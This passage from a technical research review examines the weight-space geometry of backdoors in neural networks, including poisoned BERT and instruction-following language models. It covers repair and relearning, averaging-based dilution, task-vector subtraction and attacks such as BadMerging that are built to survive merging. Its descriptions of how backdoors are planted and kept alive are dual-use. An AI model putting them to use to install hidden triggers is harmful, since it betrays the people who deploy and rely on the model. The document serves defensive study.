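| I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
| FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
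| BTI-DBF | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 100% |
| Path-aware minimisation | 1.1% → 3.9% | 1.7% → 2.7% | 1.2% → 3.3% | 4.9% → 8.3% |

All the repairs look about equally good before relearning, but the ordinary ones regain most of the backdoor during it. Networks repaired with ANP and FST, which Min and colleagues single out as state-of-the-art defences, returned to an average ASR of about 82% and 85%. The true-trigger repair ended at an average of 2.2% over the four attacks, about the same as the 2.7% for the network that never had a backdoor. A repaired network with a low ASR can therefore still be closer to the backdoor than a clean network is.

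The ordinary repairs lose their protection about halfway along the line back to the backdoored model. Consistent with this, a little training undoes them. A plausible explanation is that these repairs disconnect the trigger detector without dismantling it. In the four-neuron network, for example, we could disable the backdoor by setting the outgoing weight of neuron 3 to zero. Restoring that weight would bring the backdoor back, whereas a clean network would first have to learn a detector.

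The test is only a rough measure of distance, though. Min and colleagues kept the number of triggered images very low partly because more of them would also have planted the backdoor in the clean network. They write that the clean network's ASR would rise significantly with 10 BadNets images instead of 5, so the large contrast in the BadNets column holds only for a narrow range of image counts. We'd learn more by measuring how many triggered images each model needs to reach, say, 50% ASR.

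Not every backdoor recovered rapidly. At 1% poisoning, the Blended backdoor barely returned after ANP, with its ASR rising from 0.29% to 0.82%. BadNets recovered to only 17.94% on a ResNet-50 repaired with I-BAU. How thoroughly a repair removes a backdoor seems to depend on the attack and the architecture, as it did for the curves of Peng and colleagues.

The last row of the table, path-aware minimisation, turns the line itself into a training method. It starts from the backdoored weights and uses clean images together with the approximate triggers from BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. At each step it moves a distance ρ from the current weights towards the backdoored ones, calculates the gradient of the loss at that point, and applies the resulting update to the current weights:

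gradient taken at: w + ρ · (w₀ − w) / ‖w₀ − w‖

where w₀ is the backdoored model and w the current one. Models partway back to w₀ must therefore also classify triggered images correctly, which pushes the return of the backdoor closer to w₀.

The results for different values of ρ are the best evidence in the paper that the lines and the relearning test measure something in common. Min and colleagues found that a larger ρ raised the backdoor-error barrier along the line. For the Blended attack, it also lowered the ASR after relearning, from 33.29% at ρ = 0.1 to 2.69% at 0.5 and 0.30% at 0.9. Clean accuracy after repair fell from 94.03% to 91.99% over the whole range.

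The direction of the step also seems to matter. Min and colleagues combined the same reconstructed triggers with FT-SAM, which protects a network against small harmful weight changes but doesn't step towards the backdoored model specifically. After relearning, the ASR was at least 92% for every attack. For BadNets, relearning raised the ASR from 3.70% to 100% with this combination, but only from 1.14% to 3.90% with path-aware minimisation. The comparison is imperfect because the combination had left the Blended backdoor with an ASR of 42.49% even before relearning, and path-aware minimisation used a different ρ for different attacks.

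### Fine-tuned copies that keep the backdoor

Peng and colleagues found that triggered loss stayed low along a curve from a backdoored network to a lightly fine-tuned copy. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) reports a similar low-error path, in this case a straight one, for an attack built to survive fine-tuning. Both results seem at first to conflict with the claim that repair moves a network into another basin, since many repairs are a form of fine-tuning.

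Specifying which loss we mean resolves the conflict. The lightly fine-tuned copies still have working backdoors and stay in the region of low triggered loss, which a repaired model has left. Both may remain in the basin of clean loss. Light fine-tuning may stop before the point where the backdoor stops working, while repair continues past it, though the two don't necessarily move the weights in the same direction.

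### Networks that rely on different cues

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) describes a genuine barrier between two networks with different internal rules. The researchers added a 3 × 3 box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position indicated the correct class. A network trained on these images learns to use the box because it is easier to recognise than a cat or a truck. A second network, trained on the images without boxes, relies on the objects.

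Both networks have low error on images with a correctly placed box, since the second can ignore the box. A rise in error between them is therefore stronger evidence of a barrier than it was for Min and colleagues, whose endpoints did not both have low error on triggered images. Lubana and colleagues found a barrier on the straight line, even after they aligned the neurons, but a trained quadratic curve avoided it.

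Part of this barrier may come from imperfect alignment, since permutation often fails to remove barriers between networks of ordinary width even when both learned from the same data. The fine-tuning experiments are more convincing because the two networks share a history. Networks trained on images with boxes were fine-tuned for 100 epochs on images without them. With a small or medium learning rate (the size of each training step), the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original and kept using the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network ignored the box. If the box had revealed the class in every original training image, a barrier appeared even at small learning rates. Those networks had learned only the box, so fine-tuning had to teach them to recognize objects from scratch.

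Based on these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them, after allowing for symmetries. They define two networks' mechanisms as similar if the same changes to the input, such as moving the box, leave both networks' outputs unchanged.

Under the conjecture, a barrier between two networks implies that they use different mechanisms, but different mechanisms don't imply a barrier. So a backdoored and a repaired network need not have a barrier between them just because they respond differently to the trigger. Lubana and colleagues do expect networks with different mechanisms to lack a straight connection in general, and describe the exceptions as mainly theoretical. The clean-error results of Min and colleagues look like a practical exception, because clean error hardly rises between the two networks even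 though they respond very differently to the trigger.

A likely reason is that a backdoor doesn't change how the network does its main task. A network that classifies images by a box added to them needs a new way to classify once the boxes are gone. A backdoored network already classifies clean images by their ordinary features, because most of its training images had no trigger. Repair can therefore remove the extra rule without replacing how the network classifies everything else.

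Lubana and colleagues also used their conjecture to design a repair method, connectivity-based fine-tuning. It raises the loss partway along the line back to the original network, up to a fixed level, while a second term makes the network's internal representations of images with and without the cue more similar. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on 2,500 images without boxes, starting from a network trained on CIFAR-10 with boxes in 60% of the images. After ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, accuracy was 98.4% with the box in the right place and 23.6% with the box in a random place. After connectivity-based fine-tuning, it was 71.5% and 73.4%, so the network had stopped using the box. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the original training images had carried the cue, the corresponding accuracies after repair were still 72.9% and 23.2%.

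Path-aware minimisation does roughly the opposite by lowering the loss partway back to the old network, though it uses clean images and approximate triggers instead of images with a cue. It also removes a learned dependence. A barrier in task loss can help separate a network from its old behaviour, but a backdoor repair doesn't seem to need one.

### Pruned networks that lose the clean task first

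In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used the straight line to detect backdoors. They took networks trained on data with 1% poisoning, then repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained on the poisoned data. Clean accuracy and the ASR both stayed high up to 90% pruning. Beyond 99%, clean accuracy fell much further than the ASR. In one ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was down to 11.38%, about the level of guessing, while the ASR was still 94.49%.

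To find where this happens without using clean data, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each pruned network for ten more steps and measured training error along the line between the networks before and after those steps. Their score is the highest error on the line minus the average of the two endpoint errors. It peaked at the pruned network that best kept its ASR under extreme pruning. They expected a score of zero without an attack, because earlier work had found that networks pruned this way remain linearly connected.

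However, the score isn't good evidence of a barrier. With this averaged baseline, a drop in error from 0.9 to 0.5 over the ten steps would give a score of at least 0.2, even if the error never rose along the line. At such extreme sparsity, a few steps could well change the error that much. A high score may mean only that the pruned network is unstable, which can still be useful for detection.

The combination of a high ASR and chance-level clean accuracy is more interesting for the geometry, but it does not by itself show that the network is responding to the trigger. A network that gave the target label to every image would have an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%, close to the figures above. Chen and colleagues have some evidence against such a complete collapse. They searched for the smallest pattern that would make the pruned network output the target label and found one that was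 small but not zero. If the network gave every image that label, no pattern would be needed. For a colour-patch trigger, the pattern they found also worked as a trigger 99.6% of the time, compared with 48.0% for a pattern recovered from the unpruned network. The share of clean images that the pruned network assigns to the target class would show how much of the high ASR reflects the trigger.

Repair moves a backdoored network out of the region of low triggered loss, where the backdoor works, but keeps it in the basin of low clean loss. If most of the backdoor survives extreme pruning, then pruning does the opposite. The region of low triggered loss would then extend well outside the clean basin, and the backdoored networks that attackers deploy would lie where the two overlap.

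## What averaging and subtracting weights reveal

A repaired model is made from the backdoored one, so if clean error stays flat between the two, that may mean only that the repair changed the weights slightly. Model merging is a more independent test, because it combines a backdoored model with models that never contained its backdoor. The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. Another technique subtracts one set of weights from another to isolate the backdoor. Both treat the backdoor as an additive part of the weights, as the offset picture does.

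### Why averaging needs a common start

Averaging the weights of several models gives the centre of the shape whose corners are those models. The merged model works only if clean loss is low at that point, and clean loss there is usually high when the networks were trained from different random starting weights.

Merging therefore normally uses models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, a network already trained on a large, general dataset. These models start with the same weights and their neurons in the same order, and they usually end up close enough together for clean loss to stay low between them. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) state in *Backdoor Vectors* that their method assumes this, because sets of weights add up as needed only where straight lines between models have low loss. They attribute this to the size of the model and the amount of pretraining.

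A successful merge is thus evidence that a point between the merged models has low clean loss. It can't show that a backdoored network and an unrelated clean one share a basin, because the experimenters chose models with a common ancestor to make the merge work.

### How averaging dilutes a backdoor

In the two-weight example, the score is a · x + b · z, and the attack works when b is larger than a. Both models have a = 2, but b is 5 in the backdoored model and 0 in the clean one.

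Averaging the backdoored model with one clean model gives b = 2.5. A triggered input with x = −1 scores 0.5, so the attack still works. Averaging it with two clean models lowers b to about 1.67, so the score drops to −0.33 and the attack fails. Clean accuracy stays at 100% because a never changes.

These averages lie on the line from the backdoored model to the clean one. Averaging the backdoored model with n − 1 identical clean models gives the point t = 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two models in total and 0.67 for three. The attack stops working at t = 0.6, so it works in the average of two models but not in the average of three. A stronger backdoor still works when averaged with more clean models. With b = 20, the attack works in an average of nine models and stops working in an average of ten.

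If m of the n models carry the same backdoor, the average has b = 5m/n, and the attack works whenever more than 40% of the models carry it. If all of them do, b stays at 5 however many models are averaged. Averaging preserves both the clean task and the backdoor when the models share them. Different backdoors dilute one another. If three models have learned three different triggers, each with its own weight, each of those weights falls to 1.67 in the average and none of the attacks works, even though none of the models is clean.

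### Merging backdoored language models

In an early test of this on text, Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, fine-tuned copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned 20% of the training data with one of five attacks, all with "negative" as the target label. BadNet inserts rare words, and InsertSent inserts a whole sentence. Syntactic rephrases the text into an unusual grammatical form, LWS swaps words for synonyms, and BITE introduces words that are associated with the target label in the poisoned data. The table shows how the ASR changes as the backdoored model's share of the average shrinks.

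| Attack | Backdoored model alone | With one clean model | All five backdoored models | All five and one clean model | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the average | 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 0 |
| BadNet | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| LWS | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
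| BITE | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The last column gives the baseline, which is how often a clean model outputs the target label. With only two labels, a clean model outputs the target label whenever it misclassifies a negated or rewritten sentence, and BITE changes the text so much that this happens 41.4% of the time. Relative to this baseline, averaging all six models removes more than 95% of the effect of the BadNet, InsertSent and Syntactic backdoors, and about 85% for LWS and BITE. Averaging only the five backdoored models works almost as well, as the calculation for different triggers predicts.

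The column for one clean model is the most useful for understanding the geometry. Both models in each pair start from the same BERT weights, one is then trained on clean data and the other on poisoned data, and the merged model is the midpoint between them. The merged models had clean accuracy of 92.7% to 93.1% across all five attacks, slightly above the backdoored models' 91.9% to 92.8%. So there is no sign, at least at the midpoint, of a barrier in clean error between the backdoored and clean models.

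Backdoor error at the midpoint depends on the attack. For InsertSent it is 0.65, above the interpolated value of 0.48, so the barrier is at least 0.17. For BadNet it is 0.41, below the interpolated 0.46. By the midpoint, most InsertSent inputs have already switched but most BadNet inputs have not, so the two attacks differ in strength relative to the clean task but may still occupy the same basin.

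The ASR depends on which clean models are in the average, as well as on the backdoored model's share of it. Arora and colleagues also merged the backdoored model with clean sentiment models trained on other reviews. For BadNet, averaging it equally with one clean model left an ASR of 99.5% with the model trained on IMDB film reviews, 84.8% with the Yelp model, and 78.0% with the Amazon model. Merging with two of these clean models lowered the ASR to between 22.3% and 53.8%, and merging with all three lowered it to 13.1%. Clean accuracy stayed above 90%.

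The two-weight example suggests why the partner matters. A partner with a = 0.5, which recognises the real feature only weakly, leaves a = 1.25 and b = 2.5, so the attack succeeds easily. A partner with a = 6 leaves a = 4 and b = 2.5, and the attack fails. The outcome depends on the strength of the diluted trigger relative to the merged evidence for the true label. Training length has the expected effect. A backdoored model trained for nine epochs and merged with a clean one trained for three kept an ASR of 67.3%, the highest of the nine combinations of three, six and nine epochs.

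Averaging does not always dilute a backdoor completely. On QNLI, a dataset for judging whether a sentence answers a question, merging all six models left InsertSent with an ASR of 28.9%, compared with 11.7% for the clean model. More elaborate ways of combining the weights changed little. On the film reviews, the mean ASR over the five attacks was 23.1% with plain averaging, and 22.8% and 23.5% with two methods that weigh or prune the weights before combining them.

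For larger models that follow instructions, averaging with one clean model was sometimes enough to suppress the backdoor. In one case, it cut the rate at which the model produced the attacker's text from 98.5% to 2.0%. The backdoored model was also worse at ordinary tasks, scoring 50.0 on a word-prediction test where the clean one scored 61.8. The merged model scored 55.5, close to their mean of 55.9, and it matched or exceeded the mean on the other three ordinary benchmarks. Clean performance therefore has essentially no barrier at this midpoint, under the definition that uses interpolated endpoint values.

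### Backdoors that survive merging

Some backdoors survive merging. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, merged six copies of CLIP, each trained on a different task. The two models for satellite and aerial images had backdoors, and the four for digits, house numbers, cars and textures were clean. With the best merging method, the ASR exceeded 70% on the two backdoored tasks and averaged over 35% across all six. It also rose on some tasks whose own model was clean, such as house numbers.

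Merging models across tasks differs from merging models for the same task, because the other models don't add evidence for the true label. Suppose the pretrained model has a = 0 and b = 0 for the backdoored model's task, and fine-tuning on other tasks changes neither weight. Averaging the backdoored model with n − 1 models fine-tuned on other tasks gives a = 2/n and b = 5/n. This shrinks the clean skill and the backdoor by the same factor, so the trigger still outweighs the real feature for any n.

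If the pretrained model can already do part of the task, the other models in the merge also support the true label. With a = 1.5 in the pretrained model, the attack still works after merging with one other model but fails with three. CLIP can classify many kinds of image before any fine-tuning, so merging may weaken a simple backdoor even when the other models were trained for different tasks. Pawlak and colleagues merged a CLIP model for CIFAR-100 that had a BadNets backdoor with five clean models for other tasks, and the ASR fell to 2.0%. With five clean models for CIFAR-100 itself, it fell to 0.25%.

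They also tested BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging, and it reached 99.9% in the same mix of tasks. Its trigger is a pattern optimised against the pretrained model to exploit a weakness that existed before any backdoor was planted. Pawlak and colleagues call such triggers inherent, and show that they keep working in merges of entirely clean models, where a fixed BadNets pattern has no effect.

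This is a real case of models that share a backdoor. Every model fine-tuned from the same CLIP inherits the same weakness, so an average of them keeps it. This shared weakness may also explain how an attack can spread to tasks whose own models are clean. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the backdoor lies in weights that all the tasks use. Merging only clean models would test the two explanations, because the result would still respond to the trigger only if the weakness came from CLIP.

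When all the models had learned the same task, even BadMerging became less effective. In averages of one backdoored and nine clean models, its ASR was 27.3% on CIFAR-100 and 84.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, while BadNets fell below 0.3% on both. Including a BadNets model barely changed clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 89.73% with it and 89.70% in an average of clean models alone. However, a model with a tenth of the total weight couldn't have lowered clean accuracy much.

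### Task vectors and weight disentanglement

Averaging weights can weaken a backdoor while preserving performance on clean inputs. To test whether the backdoor is a direction in weight space, we have to isolate it. The usual tool is the task vector, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced. It is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning.

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained

By definition, adding τ to the pretrained weights restores the fine-tuned model. Adding the vectors of several tasks often gives a model that can do all of them, and subtracting a task's vector often removes that skill and leaves the others, though the definition guarantees neither result.

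Weight disentanglement, defined by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, is the property that would make such arithmetic exact. Each vector should affect only the inputs of its own task. If we add a multiple α₁ of τ₁ and α₂ of τ₂, the model should treat inputs from task 1 as if only τ₁ had been added, and inputs from task 2 as if only τ₂ had been. On all other inputs, it should behave like the pretrained model. The disentanglement error measures the departure from this for two tasks:

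ξ(α₁, α₂) = the share of task-1 inputs on which f(θ_pre + α₁τ₁) and f(θ_pre + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) give different labels, plus the share of task-2 inputs on which f(θ_pre + α₂τ₂) and f(θ_pre + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) do

An error of 0 means that neither vector interferes with the other's task, and the highest possible value is 2. For a backdoor, the two tasks are classifying clean inputs and assigning triggered inputs to the target class.

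In the two-weight example with a pretrained model at (0, 0), the clean vector is (2, 0) and the trigger vector is (0, 5). Clean inputs have z = 0, so the trigger vector can't affect them. Both vectors affect triggered inputs, because a triggered image still contains the original object. When x = −1, the trigger vector alone gives a score of 5, and both vectors together give 3. Both scores produce the same label, so the error is 0, but if we scale the trigger vector down to 0.3, the label flips and the error rises to 0.5. Clean and triggered behaviour are therefore separable in a weaker sense than two unrelated tasks, because low error on triggered inputs means that the trigger vector's effect outweighs the clean vector's.

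Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that, when weight changes are small enough for the output to change linearly, weight disentanglement requires one task's vector to be orthogonal to the gradient of the output on every input of the other task. They prove that this holds if the two tasks use separate internal features, but note that real tasks rarely do. A trigger would satisfy the condition on clean inputs if it had its own detector, like neuron 3 in the four-neuron network, but not if it worked through features that ordinary images also use.

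### Subtracting a trigger direction

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, estimated the trigger direction in CLIP without a clean model to compare with. They took a backdoored model and fine-tuned it further on 2,000 images that all carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The resulting change in the weights is their trigger vector. They then moved the backdoored model the opposite way:

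repaired weights = θ_b − α · (θ_b+t − θ_b)

where θ_b is the backdoored model, θ_b+t the same model after the extra training, and α a number chosen on a validation set. In effect, they find out which way the weights move when the backdoor grows stronger, and go backwards. The table gives their results for models poisoned at 3%. Blended mixes noise into the whole image here, and WaNet warps the image slightly.

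| Dataset | Attack | ASR before → after | Clean accuracy: pretrained | Backdoored | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | BadNets | 91.40% → 1.25% | 61.46% | 74.43% | 70.68% |
| SUN397 | Blended | 99.92% → 0.00% | 61.46% | 74.72% | 73.36% |
| SUN397 | WaNet | 99.62% → 0.00% | 61.46% | 74.71% | 73.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 99.96% → 0.02% | 62.46% | 88.77% | 85.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 99.98% → 0.18% | 62.46% | 88.71% | 85.17% |
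| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 99.72% → 0.04% | 62.46% | 88.66% | 87.61% |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 93.56% → 1.96% | 59.58% | 67.23% | 63.85% |
| ImageNet | Blended | 99.91% → 0.00% | 59.58% | 67.50% | 66.06% |
| ImageNet | WaNet | 99.86% → 0.00% | 59.58% | 67.64% | 65.77% |

Subtraction removes almost all of the backdoor and lowers clean accuracy by one to four points. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that the model keeps about 96% of its accuracy, but most of that accuracy was there before fine-tuning. The loss is larger relative to what fine-tuning added. For BadNets on ImageNet, fine-tuning had raised accuracy by 7.65 points and subtraction removed 3.38 of them, or 44% of the gain. For WaNet on CIFAR-100, subtraction removed only 4% of the gain. Subtraction therefore separates the backdoor from the clean task well but far from exactly, and how well it does so depends on the attack.

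The ASR might be low for a reason unrelated to the trigger. All 2,000 images had the same label, so the vector might encode only a preference for that label. Subtracting it would then make the model avoid the target class. This would stop the attack but barely lower accuracy on clean test images, because the target class makes up only 1% of them in CIFAR-100 and 0.1% in ImageNet.

A transfer experiment counts against this. Abdelraheem and colleagues took vectors from a backdoored ImageNet model whose target was "orange" and subtracted them from SUN397 models with the same kind of trigger but "river" as the target. The ASR fell from 91.20% to 0.99% for BadNets and from 99.80% to 1.72% for WaNet. A vector that only discouraged "orange" would not have lowered the ASR for "river", so these vectors must at least partly encode how the model processes the trigger.

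Transfer between models is also much better evidence for a common offset than removal within one model, since the two models had learned from different images. Transfer had worse side effects for some attacks than for others. Subtracting the Blended vector lowered the ASR on SUN397 from 99.85% to 5.08%, but it also removed most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, as clean accuracy fell from 74.81% to 62.91%, barely above that of the pretrained model.

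Subtraction also worked on a merged model in which a BadMerging backdoor had survived. It cut the ASR from 99.92% to 0.05%, while clean accuracy fell only from 74.96% to 74.54%. Subtracting a direction in weight space can therefore remove a backdoor that survives averaging. Averaging shrinks whatever the models don't share, while the size of the subtraction can be adjusted through α.

### What the disentanglement maps add

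Abdelraheem and colleagues attribute this success to weight disentanglement and support this with maps of the error ξ for many pairs of coefficients. The maps show a large region of low error, and they take this as evidence that clean and triggered behaviour correspond to distinct directions. How much the maps add to the evidence depends on how they defined the two vectors.

The trigger vector is the one from the extra training, scaled by the value α* that brings the ASR to zero. The clean vector is whatever remains of the total change from the pretrained model to the backdoored one:

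clean vector = (θ_b − θ_pre) − α* · trigger direction

The two vectors add up to the total change by construction, and would for any trigger direction, even a random one. Adding only the clean vector to the pretrained weights gives θ_b − α* · trigger direction, which is the repaired model. Adding both vectors gives the backdoored model.

When both coefficients are 1, the clean half of the error therefore compares the backdoored model with the repaired one on clean images. It is low if subtraction left most clean predictions unchanged, which the accuracy figures had already indicated. Low error when both coefficients are near 0 is even less informative, because all the models there are nearly identical to the pretrained one.

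The triggered half adds a test of whether the pretrained model, with only the trigger vector added, sends triggered images to the target as the backdoored model does. Low error means that a direction estimated inside the backdoored model can also install the behaviour in the pretrained model, as one would expect from an offset.

Even so, a vector that favoured the target label on every image would pass. It would send triggered images to the target, and because the clean vector is defined as the remainder, adding it back would cancel the effect on clean images. Removing the vector would mainly disturb images of the target class, which are rare. The maps alone can't rule this out, so the transfer to a different target label is stronger evidence.

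The maps also don't show that the remainder is what clean training would have produced. One could test this by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on only the clean images and using the resulting task vector in place of the remainder. The two vectors would no longer automatically add up to the backdoored model, so low error would be evidence about how clean skill and backdoor combine.

### How similar backdoor vectors are

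Pawlak and colleagues do use a separately trained clean model. Their backdoor vector is the difference between two models fine-tuned for the same task from the same pretrained weights:

backdoor vector = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

Adding λ times this vector to the clean model moves it in a straight line to the backdoored model as λ goes from 0 to 1. Pawlak and colleagues report that clean accuracy stays stable as λ grows, while the ASR rises sharply. Unlike the repaired models of Min and colleagues, this clean model had never been backdoored, so its stable accuracy along the line is stronger evidence that clean and backdoored models can share a basin of clean error, at least when they start from the same pretrained model.

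If the backdoor were one fixed offset, the vectors from different attacks and training runs should point the same way. Pawlak and colleagues compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The table gives the similarities for three image datasets, each with 100 classes.

| Vectors compared | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | TinyImageNet-100 |
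|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task vectors | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| BadMerging backdoor vectors | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| BadNets backdoor vectors | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| BadMerging with BadNets | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Unrelated vectors with millions of components would have similarities close to 0, so these look high. Pawlak and colleagues conclude that backdoors built on inherent triggers share a structure.

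However, the right baseline may be a cosine similarity of about 0.5 when two backdoor vectors subtract the same clean model or come from the same backdoored model. Suppose that we fine-tune three models without backdoors, using different random seeds, and that they end up equally far from one another. They form an equilateral triangle, so the two differences that start from the same corner meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5 from random variation alone. If the vectors have no model in common, the baseline is 0.

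Only the BadMerging vectors clearly share a direction when measured against a baseline of 0.5, and the BadNets vectors show no common direction. If the baseline is 0 instead, all of the vectors have a good deal in common. The missing comparison is with differences between pairs of clean models, chosen in the same way as the backdoored pairs.

The vectors' effects on a model are easier to interpret. Adding one backdoor vector made another attack stronger. The effect was large when the two triggers differed only in random seed or in their position on the image, and smaller when the target class or the dataset differed. A BadNets vector strengthened BadMerging, but not the reverse. Cosine similarity can't capture this asymmetry because it is the same in either order.

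Subtracting one backdoor's vector only partly removed a different backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues subtracted the vector of a plain white-square trigger, scaled to 0.3 of its size, while merging models with a BadMerging backdoor. The attack success rate fell from 84.0% to 66.8% on ImageNet-100 and from 27.3% to 20.7% on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a point. Different backdoors seem to produce overlapping but not identical displacements in weight space.

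### How much a removable direction proves

The existence of a direction that removes a backdoor proves very little, because any repaired model provides one. Subtracting the difference between the backdoored and repaired weights from the backdoored weights gives the repaired model. Such a direction is also not unique. In the two-weight example, lowering b below 2 removes the backdoor, but raising a above 5 also removes it and leaves clean accuracy at 100%. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that training CLIP to do badly on triggered images also removed the backdoor within an epoch or two, before further training damaged clean accuracy.

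The best evidence for treating a backdoor as an offset in weight space comes from tests that could have contradicted the idea. Subtracting a direction estimated from triggered images alone removed the backdoor and kept most clean accuracy. It also worked on models trained with other images and another target label. A backdoored model and a clean one fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights had no visible barrier in clean accuracy between them. For fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, then, the backdoor behaves roughly like an offset within a shared clean basin, although it overlaps with what clean fine-tuning learned and its direction varies with the attack.

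It is an open question whether this holds without a shared pretrained starting point. Abdelraheem and colleagues repeated the subtraction on a convolutional network and on a transformer pretrained without captions. ASRs were about 5% or less afterwards, so the effect isn't limited to CLIP's usual design. But both networks were pretrained, and there is reason to think this matters. Abdelraheem and colleagues cite earlier reports that disentanglement emerges as models and datasets grow, and they lost less accuracy with a larger CLIP. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) also ties the modular structure behind task arithmetic to large pretrained models.

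Neither averaging nor transfer should be expected to work between networks with different random starting weights unless their neurons are aligned first. Within one network, the estimate requires only the backdoored model and a copy trained further on triggered images, not a pretrained ancestor. The same subtraction could therefore be tried on a small ResNet trained from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10. If it removed the backdoor with little increase in clean loss, pretraining would not be what makes a backdoor separable. If clean loss rose sharply, the separable offsets found in CLIP would be due more to pretraining than to the nature of backdoors.

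## How wide the backdoored region is

Averaging and subtraction move a backdoored model's weights in a few chosen directions. The width of the backdoored region is how far the weights can move in any direction before the backdoor stops working. If even small changes disable it, the region of low triggered loss around the model is narrow. The published evidence looks contradictory. In one experiment on image classifiers, random noise ruined the classifier but the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. A study of language models found backdoors in basins so narrow that routine fine-tuning erased them.

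### How to measure width

Researchers can measure the region's width by adding random noise to the weights, moving them in a direction chosen for its effect, or training the network further. They need to record clean loss and triggered loss separately at several distances from the original weights. If only triggered loss rises, the backdoor is more fragile than the ordinary task, but if clean loss rises too, the whole network may be breaking down.

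Sharpness describes how fast a loss rises near a given point. Let u be a direction of length 1 in weight space and r the distance moved along it. For small r,

L(w + r · u) ≈ L(w) + r · gᵀu + ½ · r² · uᵀHu

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the rise in loss depends on uᵀHu, the curvature in direction u. Some papers define sharpness as the largest curvature in any direction, and others define it as the average over all directions.

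The backdoored region can be much wider in a typical random direction than in the most sensitive one. Suppose a network has a million weights, and the loss on triggered inputs has a curvature of 100 along one of them and 0 along the rest. Moving 0.1 along the sensitive weight raises the loss by ½ · 0.1² · 100 = 0.5. A random direction has an average curvature of only 100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0001, so the same rise takes a move of about 100, which is a thousand times as far.

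Sharpness also depends on how the weights are scaled. In the four-neuron network, the trigger detector has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the attack works as long as their product exceeds 2. Weights of 10 and 0.3 give exactly the same function. If we lower the outgoing weight by 0.2, the original still has a product of 2.8, so the attack works, but the rescaled copy has 10 · 0.1 = 1, so the attack fails. The curvature along the outgoing weight is 100 times greater in the copy.

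Changing weights in proportion to their size avoids this particular problem. Cutting the outgoing weight by 10% gives a product of 2.7 in both networks. Without such a correction, a difference in sharpness between two networks may reflect only how each divides the same function between its layers.

### Random noise in image classifiers

Zhao and colleagues added random noise to backdoored networks as a baseline for their curve-based repair method. They set the standard deviation of the noise to the absolute difference between two backdoored networks trained on the same poisoned data. If they did this weight by weight, a noisy copy was typically about as far from the original as the other network was, which is a very large change.

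The table shows their averages over 50 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 network. The "path-aware" networks come from a test in which the attacker had also trained a backdoored curve between the two. The last column is calculated from the clean accuracy, as explained below.

| Network | Clean accuracy with noise | ASR with noise | Highest possible rate of target labels without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
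| VGG, first | 21% | 97% | 88% |
| VGG, second | 24% | 91% | 84% |
| ResNet, first | 12% | 95% | 98% |
| ResNet, second | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| Path-aware VGG, first | 38% | 91% | 69% |
| Path-aware VGG, second | 35% | 86% | 72% |

As with the heavily pruned networks, the damaged networks may be giving the target label to almost every input, so these ASRs don't necessarily show that the backdoor is far more robust than the ordinary task. A network that gave every input the target label would have an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%, and the two ResNets come very close to both figures.

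Clean accuracy limits how much of the ASR such a collapse can explain. The first VGG labels 21% of clean images correctly. If the ten classes are equally common, at most 10 of those 21 points can come from the target class, so at least 11 come from the other nine. The network therefore correctly labels at least 12% of the images in those nine classes, which leaves at most 88% that can get the target label without the trigger. With the trigger, 97% do, so the trigger accounts for at least 9 percentage points of the ASR.

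The path-aware networks give better evidence that the trigger still works, since it must account for at least 22 points in one and 14 in the other. The ResNets' results could occur without any effect of the trigger. These are all lower limits, and the true effect could be much larger. As with the pruned networks, the share of clean images that get the target label would show how much the trigger contributes. Another test would be to add the noise to a network whose backdoor gives every class its own target, because a network that gave every image the same label would then have an ASR of only about 10%.

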